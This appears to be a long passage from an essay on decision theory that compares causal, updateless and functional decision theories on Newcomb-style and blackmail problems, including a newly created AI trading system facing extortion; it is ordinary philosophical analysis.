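Sjölander works out how strong that causal link has to be in Newcomb's problem. He takes the position of a policy-maker who can decide which decision theory everyone follows and wants the highest average payoff. Suppose that switching people from a two-boxing theory to a one-boxing theory raises the probability that the predictor foresees one-boxing by an amount Δ. The policy-maker should switch them if

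Δ > small prize / large prize.

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. If the switch doesn't affect the forecast, because the predictor relies on age or education and the policy changes neither, Δ is zero and the policy-maker should let people take both boxes.

For blackmail, the designer can use the same formula that priced the binding device, and should build a refuser when hD is larger than eL. This means that building a refuser has to prevent more than a fraction 1 − D/L of the threats that a payer would receive. That fraction is one-third in the virus case and 99.9% in Mechanical Blackmail.

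The same two sums, $1,000 and $1,000,000, make the policy-maker's test in Newcomb's problem very easy to pass and the designer's test in Mechanical Blackmail very hard. One-boxing costs only $1,000, even when the predictor is wrong, but when a threat comes anyway, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying.

The recommendation also depends on the order of events. Suppose the researcher had studied the programmers instead of the program, forecast that they would build a system that pays, and planted the virus while they were still writing it. Like an agent that has already received the threat, the programmers can no longer cause her to hold back, so CDT recommends that they build a system that pays.

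Arbital describes the equivalent case in Newcomb's problem, with an AI as the designer. A causal reasoner that writes the code for a new agent will have it take one box if the predictor examines the new agent, but both if the predictor examined the designer and worked out what it would build. In the blackmail case, a new system written by a causal reasoner would refuse to pay a researcher who had stolen the new system's code, even if she stole it before the system first ran, because the designer wrote that code. The new system would pay a researcher who had stolen the designer's code and predicted from it what the designer would build, and so would every later system descended from it.

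## How an agent can refuse without having committed beforehand

An agent that never had the chance to bind itself can still refuse a threat if, once the threat arrives, it still counts the deterrent value of refusing. Two decision theories require this. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares later built functional decision theory (FDT) on similar lines. UDT combines policy selection with logical dependence. An agent that uses only policy selection will refuse some blackmailers but will still pay one who predicts its behavior from its old source code.

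### Choosing a policy first

An agent that selects policies chooses the one with the best expected result, judged by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. It then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the stock-market case, a policy of paying costs $100 million, and a policy of refusing costs nothing because the researcher never plants the virus. So the agent chooses the policy of refusing, and follows it even if it finds a virus in place.

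Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing a policy. "Do whatever looks best in the light of the observation" is itself a policy, so a policy selector can adopt it whenever it is the best one available. An agent that updates on everything it sees can't always imitate a policy selector. But this comparison averages over everything the agent thought possible beforehand. An agent that already faces the virus ends up $50 million worse off if it refuses than if it pays.

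Causal reasoners can select policies too. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define an updateless version of CDT, which recommends the policy π that maximizes

E(V | do(policy = π)).

This formula replaces the act in ordinary CDT with a policy, π, and does not condition on the observation. Both changes are necessary for the agent to refuse. An agent that compared policies but still took the blackmail letter as given would find that every policy of refusing costs it $1,000,000, so it would pay. When the agent no longer takes the letter as given, setting its policy to "refuse" also changes the forecast, because in these graphs an arrow runs from an agent's policy to any accurate prediction of its behaviour.

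In Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from an old copy of its code, which the agent may since have rewritten. Changing the agent's present policy doesn't change that copy, so the policy has no causal effect on the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that updateless CDT still recommends paying the researcher.

The two cases differ less than they seem to, because in Counterfactual Blackmail the researcher also works from a copy of the code. Updateless CDT recommends refusing there only if the causal model treats the agent's policy as the very thing she read. If the model treats the running program and the stolen copy as separate objects, the arrow from the agent's policy to her prediction disappears in that case too, and the agent pays. The newly switched-on trading system, whose code the researcher read last week, needs a reason to refuse that doesn't depend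 on whether the model treats the program and the copy as one object.

### Logical dependence

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when people enter 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who sees one can infer what the other shows. This is logical dependence, a link between two events that holds because both result from the same computation.

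Yudkowsky and Soares call logical dependence "subjunctive dependence" and count ordinary causation as a special case. If a scribe writes down what a calculator in Paris shows, her note depends on the result of the sum just as the display does. Coincidence doesn't create this dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Errors, such as a cosmic ray corrupting one of the displays, weaken logical dependence but don't eliminate it.

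A researcher who works through an agent's code to predict what it will do resembles the second calculator. Under UDT, the agent therefore supposes that its algorithm outputs "refuse" wherever it runs, including inside the researcher's forecast. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with discovering this idea independently.

They test the combination on a version of Retro Blackmail that is very similar to the new trading system because the agent gets no chance to rewrite itself. Their program has two policies, Pay and Refuse, and a list of outcomes from best to worst: lose nothing, lose $100 million, lose $150 million. Starting with the best outcome, it searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers, that one of the policies leads to that outcome.

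The program can prove that Refuse leads to losing nothing. The researcher's calculation of its choice must give the same answer as the program itself, so if it refuses, she foresees the refusal and doesn't plant the virus. It can't prove the same of Pay, because she would foresee the payment and plant the virus. Once the program finds the proof for Refuse, it stops searching and refuses, without comparing a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million, which is the only comparison a causal reasoner makes.

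MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether they update on observations and by how they connect a choice to the rest of the world. A theory can condition on the choice, intervene on it in a physical causal model, or intervene on it in a model that also includes logical dependence. The table gives their verdicts on Transparent Newcomb, where the chooser can see into both boxes, and on the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. The last column shows the results of the same calculations for Retro Blackmail.

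| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma against a copy | Retro Blackmail, virus in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both boxes | Cooperate | Pay |
| CDT | Take both boxes | Defect | Pay |
| FDT with updating | Take both boxes | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless EDT | Take one box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | Take one box | Defect | Pay |
| FDT | Take one box | Cooperate | Refuse |

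An agent refuses in Retro Blackmail only if it doesn't update on the virus and also treats its copy's choice as depending on its own. Logical dependence isn't enough by itself. An FDT agent that updates will cooperate with its copy, but once it takes the virus as given, it has nothing to gain by refusing.

### Running FDT on the blackmail letter

FDT recommends the act *a* that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

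As in the formula for CDT, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and V is the value of what happens. G is a graph of logical and causal dependencies. In the agent's model, the variable FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure on those inputs. The agent can use this variable without knowing its value, much as someone can write "the answer to this sum" before working it out.

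CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act, whereas FDT intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure. A CDT agent also holds fixed the fact that the letter has come. An FDT agent uses the letter only to determine which output it is choosing, the one its procedure gives after reading a letter or the one it gives when no letter has come.

The agent's model of Mechanical Blackmail, in which a program will publish a secret unless the agent pays, contains these variables:

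- FDT(letter) is what the procedure outputs if a letter comes: pay or refuse.
- FDT(no letter) is what it outputs otherwise.
- Blackmailer is whether she starts the program, which depends on FDT(letter).
- Act is what the agent does. It follows FDT(letter) if she started the program and FDT(no letter) if she didn't.
- V depends on Blackmailer and Act.

Suppose the letter has come and the blackmailer is a perfect predictor. The agent first supposes that FDT(letter) is "pay". The blackmailer then starts the program, the agent pays, and V is −$1,000. Next, the agent supposes that FDT(letter) is "refuse". The blackmailer then doesn't start the program, so no letter comes and V is 0. Since 0 is better than −$1,000, the agent refuses, even though the letter has already come.

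Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent imagines while weighing its options to notes on scratch paper, which it throws away afterward. These scenarios are separate from its beliefs about the actual world. The agent believes the letter is real, and it doesn't think its choice sends a signal into the past.

But in the scenario where the procedure outputs "refuse", the agent never refuses anybody. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, concludes from this that FDT can't be about what would happen if the agent performed an act, since it is trivially true that if the agent refused, it would refuse. He recommends that FDT's defenders say openly that they are instead supposing that FDT outputs a certain answer to a certain problem. This is a fair correction, and it also shows how far FDT departs from the ordinary idea of weighing one's options.

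An FDT agent that has received the blackmail letter does not want to switch temporarily to CDT and pay, because it calculates that a decision procedure allowing this exception would attract blackmailers.

### Choosing against a visible fact

Transparent Newcomb is a clearer example of this way of choosing. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. The agent now sees both boxes full, so it would get $1,000 more by taking both.

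An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. It compares what its procedure would earn with each output, and assumes that it would take both boxes if the second were empty:

One box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

When the agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines that the second box is probably empty, even though it can see the money. This is because it considers what its procedure's output leads to, and most agents whose procedures output "take both" never see a full box.

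Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the many people who find this absurd often approve of the same reasoning in Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is there. She has no way to make him pay. When they arrive, he can see that he is safe, just as the agent can see that the box is full. Paying would gain him nothing, but most people think he should pay.

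Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, with a rescue in place of the million. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that intuitions about the two differ because of the framing, or because cheating a rescuer is morally wrong. If the moral wrong explains the difference, the hitchhiker case lends little support to refusing a blackmailer, because nobody owes a blackmailer anything.

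Blackmail also differs from both cases in what the agent has gained from its policy. The hitchhiker in the city and the agent looking at a million dollars have already benefited from their policies, and following them means giving up only a small part of that gain. A refuser who receives a blackmail letter has gained nothing from its policy this time. The predictor was wrong about it, and it is about to lose $999,000 more than a payer would.

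Problems in which the agent can see the prediction also need careful wording. Suppose the predictor fills the box if she thinks the agent will take one box, without specifying what the agent sees. An agent could make either prediction wrong by taking one box only when the million is missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast the agent's policy, or one part of it, such as what it would do on seeing a full box.

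A blackmail problem worded in terms of the agent's actual behaviour has a different defect, which is that it can leave the outcome undetermined. If the blackmailer sends a letter exactly when the agent will pay, then for an agent disposed to pay, both "letter and payment" and "no letter and no payment" fit the description. Basing the blackmailer's choice on what the agent would do if a letter came removes the ambiguity.

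### When refusing is the better policy

The average losses that set the price of a binding device also tell the agent which output is better. Outputting "pay" costs hD on average, where h is the hit rate, and outputting "refuse" costs eL, where e is the error rate. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

eL < hD.

So an agent that follows FDT refuses in exactly the cases where it would have wanted to bind itself to refuse, without needing a commitment device. The condition for refusing can be rearranged as h/e > L/D, which means that payers must be threatened more than L/D times as often as refusers. In Mechanical Blackmail, L/D is 1,000. In the stock-market case, where D is 100 and L is 150, it is only 1.5, so refusing is better when e/h is below 2/3.

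At the error rate of 0.0009 that Yudkowsky and Soares consider, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. It refuses even when it has received the letter and can infer from it that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes.

They then give 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent would pay. But at that rate refusing costs only $110 on average, so it is a better policy than before. The agent should pay only when the error rate is above 0.1%, so they probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average.

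Under this rule, an agent still pays a threatener who ignores predictions and threatens everyone alike, because refusing deters nobody. A causal reasoner would do the same. Here e equals h, so the condition for refusing becomes L < D, which is false in any case worth discussing.

An FDT agent also pays any demand below eL/h. With e at 0.0009 and h at 1, a policy of refusing would cost $900, so the agent pays a demand for $800. In the stock-market case, a researcher who always threatens payers and wrongly threatens one refuser in ten could extract up to $15 million from an FDT agent and almost $150 million from a causal reasoner.

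### Committing before the universe began

A simpler rule might seem to work as well without mentioning computations. Under this rule, the agent makes the choice that a causal reasoner would have wanted to commit to if it had had a free chance to do so before the universe began. Nobody could have copied the reasoner's code or made a forecast by then, so the imagined commitment would cause the researcher to stay away. An agent following the rule therefore refuses in Retro Blackmail, however old the stolen code is. The rule also suits a brand-new AI because it doesn't depend on the agent's actual history.

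The rule fails when two agents are alike without any common cause. Suppose two alien species arise soon after the universe begins, so far apart that no signal has passed between them. Each builds an AI, and by coincidence the two AIs have the same source code. The AIs spread, meet, and play a prisoner's dilemma.

The two copies of the program will make the same choice, so each would do better if both cooperated. But a commitment by one copy could never have caused the other to do anything, however early it was made. The rule therefore recommends defecting, while UDT recommends cooperating. A defender could extend the imaginary commitment to cover every copy of the program. The rule would then recommend cooperating, but only by relying on the logical dependence between the copies' choices, even if this is described as a commitment.

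The objection matters more for a general theory of choice than for blackmail. A threatener who studied the agent's code was influenced by whoever wrote it, so a commitment made before the code was written would have influenced her too. The rule and UDT give different answers only when the threatener came up with the same program independently. Both need some set of beliefs from which to judge policies, and it isn't obvious which beliefs a new AI should use. The agents the rule is meant to help also won't adopt it. A causal reasoner that expects Retro Blackmail sees no benefit in doing so, for the same reason that it sees no benefit in installing a patch.

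### Theories based on dispositions

Similar proposals existed before FDT. Schwarz names two close precursors, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the account in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and says that cases like blackmail motivated both. Soares and Fallenstein consider a procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 similar to Dai's. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz puts Fisher's theory, FDT and Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory" in one family. He says that under all three, an agent should choose an act according to whether agents who do well are disposed to choose it.

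The theories differ in what the agent supposes when it compares its options. In Meacham's, it compares whole policies. MacDermott and colleagues note that he forbids agents to follow policies that would falsify an accurate prediction, whereas they change what the predictor forecasts. A disposition is a fact about one agent, while FDT concerns a function that many agents may compute. This distinction doesn't matter if the blackmailer examined the agent herself, since her forecast tracks the agent's disposition and its function equally well. It would matter for the aliens' AIs, because changing one machine's disposition leaves the other unchanged.

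Schwarz approaches this family by way of binding. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would bind itself to take one box if it knew about Newcomb's problem in advance. But when the time came, it would be carrying out a plan, not deciding anything. Spohn suggests that one could go further and bind oneself now, in case a predictor ever turns up. Fisher, Meacham, and Yudkowsky and Soares in effect go further still, and have the agent deliberately choose what a well-bound agent would do automatically.

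Schwarz doubts that the general binding would benefit the agent. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Someone committed to taking one box in the original problem gets $1,000 in this case, and someone committed to taking both gets $1,001,000. A similar case for blackmail would involve an eccentric donor who rewards anyone she predicts would pay a blackmailer.

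Yudkowsky and Soares would call both cases unfair, because the result depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. But a UDT agent chooses one policy for every situation, so it can weigh the donor against the blackmailers by how likely it is to meet each. If donors are common enough, it should be disposed to pay. UDT alone therefore doesn't imply that a new AI should refuse blackmail, because the right policy depends on what the AI has reason to expect.

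### What would be true if a computation had a different output

In the calculations above, someone had already supplied the graph G. Nobody has an accepted account of how an agent could work it out.

The output of a function is a mathematical fact, so it is hard to say what would happen if it were different. If the agent's procedure outputs "refuse", asking what would happen if it output "pay" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They considered having the agent ask instead what would happen if it used a different function, but the predictor is studying the function the agent really uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine her forecast changing too, which raises the same difficulty again.

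Schwarz thinks the difficulty may be fatal. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in "suppose there were a largest prime", they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if we suppose that a procedure that actually refuses were to pay, it follows both that the blackmailer starts her program and that she doesn't.

This happens in the proof-searching version of UDT. Soares and Fallenstein consider a trivial program that always refuses. We can prove in arithmetic that the program never pays, and since anything follows from a falsehood, we can also prove that if it pays, it loses nothing. A proof search that evaluates the program's options can therefore rate paying as the program's best policy.

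The proof search avoids the trap when it evaluates itself. If it proved that it would not choose a certain policy, it would choose that policy, contradicting the proof. So no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. This rule protects one unusual program but doesn't explain what the supposition means for any other.

The method also needs an impossibly powerful computer to determine whether proofs exist, and it handles only certainties. If the blackmailer errs with probability 0.0009, the method cannot prove what would follow from paying or refusing.

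Drawing a graph by hand, as in the example of the letter, avoids proofs, but an agent building the graph for itself would have to recognize its own algorithm inside other systems, perhaps in another programming language or in disguise. It would also have to work out how its output relates to that of a rough model that resembles its algorithm without copying it.

Schwarz also raises a problem about probabilities. An agent that supposes a false output presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false, so its probabilities break the ordinary rules. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support for FDT from James Joyce's theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will maximize expected utility. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities obey the ordinary rules and that, when the agent evaluates an act,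 it supposes a situation in which it performs that act. FDT seems to violate both assumptions, the second most obviously in blackmail, because if the agent outputs "refuse", nobody blackmails it and it has no threat to refuse.

He also asks whether the agent should hold FDT's outputs in all other problems fixed when it considers FDT giving a different output in this one. If not, an agent might refuse a blackmailer because of the advantages of acting differently in an unrelated problem.

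Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people do reason about logical impossibilities. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal reasoners are no better off, since a deterministic machine can perform only one act and its alternatives are equally imaginary.

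Schwarz seems right to reject the comparison with causal reasoning. For a machine to act differently, its past may have to be different or one of its parts broken, but arithmetic doesn't have to change. The analogy with mathematicians is better, but it covers only questions that are still open, and whether 6288 + 1048 equals 3159 is already settled.

An agent that hasn't finished deliberating is in the mathematicians' position, because it doesn't yet know its own output. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, make use of this. They write UDT with ordinary conditional expectations, calculated from the agent's prior beliefs. In one version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to the present observation by maximizing

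E(V | my policy gives act a for observation x).

In the other, UDT 1.1, it chooses its whole policy at once by maximizing

E(V | my policy is π).

An agent uncertain about its own policy doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, because the condition is neither contradictory nor trivial for it. Soares and Fallenstein had already seen that trouble might return for an agent that knows itself well enough to be certain it will refuse. Such an agent gives paying a probability of zero, so the expectation for paying is undefined, as it is in EDT.

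UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If an agent using UDT 1.0 knows this is the second request and expects that it pressed red the first time, it will press red again. An agent using UDT 1.1 will press green both times. A single blackmail letter doesn't require this kind of coordination, and an agent using either version will refuse to pay.

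Demski and colleagues also sketch a proof that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, if a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. For any policy that involves rewriting, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same value. CDT lacks this stability. Demski and colleagues don't find the result very satisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. Their corresponding result for UDT 1.0 has to assume that no coordination traps arise.

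The rule eL < hD only appears to avoid these problems, because it takes e and h as given. For an FDT agent, e is the probability that a threat would come if its procedure output "refuse", and nobody knows how to derive that kind of probability. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, meaning that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent that follows FDT could find out what it needs to know.

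Schwarz suggests a way to make the supposition less mysterious. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses in this situation, which is an ordinary claim that could have been true or false. If the system had been a refuser, its code would have been different, and the researcher who read the code would have forecast a refusal. Schwarz himself thinks one should pay the blackmailer, but someone who disagrees could use his suggestion. It doesn't cover the case of the aliens, but it doesn't need to in order to handle blackmail.

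Evidence can sometimes show how often a blackmailer threatens agents that pay and agents that refuse. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could randomly assign these policies to similar agents before the blackmailer examines them, then count how many agents with each policy she threatens. Updateless EDT needs only records of what happened to agents that paid and agents that refused. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. Updateless EDT recommends refusing in Retro Blackmail without needing a theory of impossible suppositions. But it does need a record of similar agents that faced similar predictors, and the first AI of its kind may not have one in the first second of its existence.

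## How the verdict for a newly created AI depends on the basis of the prediction

FDT recommends refusing to pay only when the blackmailer's prediction depends on what the agent's reasoning concludes. It can therefore recommend paying one blackmailer and refusing another who sends an identical threat, if the two made their predictions in different ways. A newly created AI may not know how its blackmailer made the prediction.

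The new trading system learns in its first moment that a researcher has planted the virus, and it can pay her $100 million or lose $150 million. The table lists five ways this could have come about. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss blackmail only by a predictor who models the agent itself, so the verdicts for the other four are inferences from their formula and from UDT's rule for choosing policies.

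| How the threat came about | What FDT or UDT recommends |
|---|---|
| She ran or analysed the system's code | Refuse |
| She guessed from how other AIs behave | Pay, unless they share its reasoning |
| She may have done either | Refuse if the chance that she analysed its code is above one-third |
| She created the system because she expected it to pay | Pay, if it values existing at more than the demand |
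| The threat was already among its initial beliefs | UDT: pay. FDT: depends on how those beliefs describe her decision |

CDT recommends paying in every row, because the virus is in place and paying stops it.

### A forecast from the system's own code

Suppose the researcher predicted the system's answer by running its code on a copy of her letter, or by working through the code by hand. Her prediction then depends on the system's reasoning, so FDT recommends refusing to pay as long as she rarely makes mistakes.

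It doesn't matter that the system had never run when she made her forecast. If anything, being new makes it easier to predict. A forty-year-old's answer may depend on experiences that no predictor knows about, but apart from hardware faults and random numbers, everything that could affect the new system's answer is in its code or in the letter.

But FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer made her prediction by following the AI's reasoning. Suppose she had the code but read only a programmer's note at the top of the file, which describes the system as cautious, and guessed from it that the AI would pay. She would have read the same note and made the same guess if the code led to a refusal. Refusing would not have deterred her, so FDT recommends paying.

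### A forecast from other AIs

Suppose the researcher never saw the code but looked up how fifty other trading systems had responded to similar threats. Forty-nine had paid, so she assumed the new one would too. Her forecast may well be right, but it doesn't depend on the new system's reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this difference with the smoking lesion, an old problem in decision theory. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. FDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's decision, so abstaining can't make it less likely. Their test is whether a causal reasoner would bind itself in advance. It would commit to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor examines it, but it would turn down a device that stopped it from smoking, because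 that wouldn't prevent the cancer.

They consider the smoking problem badly confused because it requires people to choose without knowing their own desires, but the test works for blackmail. Even if someone had, before the researcher made her forecast, bound the new system to refuse, she would still have seen forty-nine payments out of fifty and planted the virus. She makes the threat whatever the system's procedure outputs, so refusing only raises the loss by $50 million, and FDT recommends paying.

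The verdict changes if the other systems ran the same program as the new system and received the same letter, because their answers are then outputs of its own procedure. If it supposes that the procedure outputs "refuse", it must also suppose that the others refused and that the researcher would therefore have left it alone. But if the new system uses FDT and knows that forty-nine of the others paid, it has good evidence that they reasoned differently, since the same reasoning would have led them to refuse.

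FDT and updateless EDT can disagree about forecasts of this sort. Suppose the system initially thinks there is a 50% chance that most AIs of its generation would pay and a 50% chance that most would refuse. It also thinks its own answer has a 90% chance of matching the majority's, and the researcher threatens it only if the majority would pay. Updateless EDT treats the system's answer as evidence about the majority, so the chance of a threat is 10% if the system refuses and 90% if it pays. Refusing then loses $15 million on average, and paying loses $90 million. If the other AIs reason independently, FDT keeps the chance of a threat at 50% for both answers, so refusing costs $75 million on average and paying costs $50 million.

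Updateless EDT therefore recommends refusing here, and FDT recommends paying. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the two theories disagree only about badly defined problems, but this one doesn't look badly defined. A defender of updateless EDT could answer that if a system fully understood its own reasons, it would no longer see its answer as evidence about the others, but a system in its first second may not understand itself that well.

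### Pragmatic FDT and the search for real links

A proposal known as pragmatic FDT gives the agent a procedure for deciding whether a forecast really tracks its reasoning. It avoids the question of what would be true if a computation had a different output, and it has four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how well that would turn out.
2. Search the world for processes that probably match the agent's own decision process.
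3. For each match, find the policy that would do best if the other process changed along with the agent's. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real, and assume that otherwise the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. Adopt the best such policy if it beats the CDT result. If none does, follow CDT.

Two processes match if someone can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. This deals with the objection to FDT that it is hard to say whether an ordinary calculator runs the same algorithm as a foreign one that displays the opposite sign. Under pragmatic FDT this doesn't matter, because anyone can convert one display into the other by changing the sign. The match can also be partial. A player facing its copy in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know only that they will both make the same choice.

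People already know how to look for matches. The easiest case is an exact copy of a program, which will behave the same way on another machine unless timing or a hardware fault interferes. Different programs can also match, as when two sorting programs produce the same sorted list. When nobody can see inside a process, testers can search for an input on which it differs from the agent. A person who claims to be a predictor can be tested in a randomized trial. For the researcher, an experimenter could take a group of similar systems, install a patch that makes them refuse in a randomly chosen half, and see whether her forecasts differ accordingly. A forecast based on a gene would fail such a test even if the gene had a 99.9% correlation with people's choices, because changing their choices wouldn't change the gene.

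The new trading system can't run a trial on the researcher before its deadline. But it could ask her for a log of its reasoning up to the point of decision and compare it with its own thoughts so far. A close match would be strong evidence that she had run its code.

However, the AI shouldn't rely on the researcher's own account of how she made her prediction. Suppose it pays anyone who claims to have looked only at other AIs. A researcher who has read its code will know this and make the claim falsely. Believing such claims therefore attracts the same threats as paying everyone.

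Pragmatic FDT supposedly has the agent ignore the match and fall back on CDT when others use predictions to extort it, but this claim doesn't fit the theory's own steps. Falling back on CDT helps in XOR Blackmail, where CDT recommends refusing. When the virus is real, however, CDT recommends paying, so the agent would hand over $100 million.

The four steps lead to a different answer. Following CDT loses $100 million. A policy of refusing loses nothing if the researcher's forecast matches the system's reasoning, and $150 million if it doesn't. When a match is likely enough, refusing beats the CDT result, and under step 4 the agent should refuse. In discussing a ransomware attack, the proposal also defends refusal as something a good policy requires, even when it leads to a loss. The claim about falling back on CDT can therefore apply only to cases like XOR Blackmail.

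### When the system can't tell how she made the forecast

Let q be the probability that the researcher's forecast tracks the system's reasoning. Assume that she never makes a mistake when it does, and that she makes the threat anyway when it doesn't. A policy of paying then always costs D, the demand. A policy of refusing costs nothing with probability q and costs L, the loss, with probability 1 − q. Refusing is better if

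(1 − q)L < D, that is, if q > 1 − D/L.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't work out this mixed case. The threshold follows from the rule eL < hD, with h = 1 and e = 1 − q.

With the virus, the threshold is one-third, so the system can refuse even if it thinks the researcher probably looked only at other AIs. In Mechanical Blackmail, the threshold is 0.999, so an agent should pay if it thinks there is even a 1% chance that the forecast has some other basis.

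The threshold rises if a forecast based on the agent's reasoning can still be wrong. Let ε be the probability that a researcher who follows the reasoning still mistakes a refuser for a payer. The condition is then q > (1 − D/L)/(1 − ε). With ε at 10%, the threshold for the virus rises only to 0.37. In Mechanical Blackmail, the threshold reaches 1 when ε is 0.1%, so if ε is any higher, the agent should pay even if it is sure that the blackmailer read its code.

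The assumption that the threat comes anyway is the least favourable one for refusing. A researcher who studies other AIs might find that they mostly refuse, and stay away. Let t be the probability that she makes the threat when her forecast doesn't track the system's reasoning. Refusing is then better if

q/(1 − q) > t(L − D)/D.

| Chance of a threat when the forecast doesn't track the reasoning (t) | Lowest q for refusing, Mechanical Blackmail | Lowest q for refusing, stock-market virus |
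|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.005 |

Critics object that FDT's advice changes abruptly as a predictor becomes slightly more sophisticated, although nothing important seems to change at that point. When the calculation includes q, the values of the two policies change gradually and the advice switches where they cross, as it does in any theory that compares expected values.

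It is harder to say which value of q the system should use. Suppose it would have put q at one-half before reading the letter. That is above the one-third threshold in the virus case, so UDT recommends refusing. But a researcher whose forecast tracked the system's reasoning would have foreseen the refusal and sent no letter. So once the system decides to refuse, it can be certain that the researcher's forecast had some other basis and that its refusal deterred nobody.

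A system that revised q after reading the letter would keep reversing its decision. If it expects to refuse, the letter is evidence that q is 0, and it should pay. If it expects to pay, the letter is no evidence either way, so q stays at one-half and it should refuse. It is indifferent only if it thinks paying and refusing are equally likely, which makes the revised q exactly one-third. UDT avoids this problem by using the value of q the system had before the letter. If the letter is the system's first experience, that value has to come from the beliefs its programmers gave it.

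### Whether the system might be the simulation

If the researcher made her forecast by simulating the system, the system may itself be the simulation. That possibility can give even a causal reasoner a motive to refuse, depending on how likely the system thinks it is to be the simulation.

Let c be the probability, by the system's lights, that it is the simulation. Assume that it follows CDT, cares about the real system's losses, and expects the real system to pay. Assume also that the researcher stays away if the simulation refuses. The real system then loses these amounts:

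| | This is the simulation | This is the real system |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | D, because the threat follows and the real system pays | D |
| **Refuse** | 0, because no threat follows | L |

Paying costs D either way, and refusing costs (1 − c)L on average. The system therefore refuses only if c > 1 − D/L. This is the same threshold as for q, because c is also the probability that refusing prevents the threat.

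A causal reasoner that gives even odds to being simulated refuses to pay for the virus, since one-half is above the threshold of one-third. To refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, it would have to be 99.9% sure that it was simulated. If it expects the real system to refuse, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(2L − D), which is one-quarter for the virus and just under one-half for Mechanical Blackmail. So at even odds, it refuses to pay for the virus regardless of what it expects the real system to do.

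More simulations might raise c. Suppose the researcher runs n simulations and threatens the system only if all of them pay. If the system thinks it is equally likely to be any of the n simulations or the original, c is n/(n + 1), and in Mechanical Blackmail it refuses only if n is greater than 999. If she instead threatens the system when most of the simulations pay, a single refusal usually doesn't affect whether she makes the threat, so a causal reasoner that expects the others to pay will pay too.

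The assumption about the system's goals is plausible for a trading program whose only goal is the company's balance, but it fails for an agent that cares only about itself. If the researcher is going to delete the simulation anyway, a selfish agent's choice can affect it only if it is real, so it pays.

The simulation must also be unable to tell that it is one. A system that could tell would do best to refuse when simulated and pay when real. The researcher would then predict a refusal and not threaten it, and if she threatened it by mistake, it would lose D instead of L. So she has good reason to make the simulation convincing. This is easy with a new system because it has no memories to check against, and its first second of real existence looks just like the first second of a simulation.

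In a 2020 comment on Schwarz's essay, a reader quoted a version of this argument by a LessWrong user called dxu. Schwarz had objected that someone who has received a threat can't choose not to have received it. According to dxu, the person in the story may be real or only hypothetical, and the decision whether to pay determines which. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

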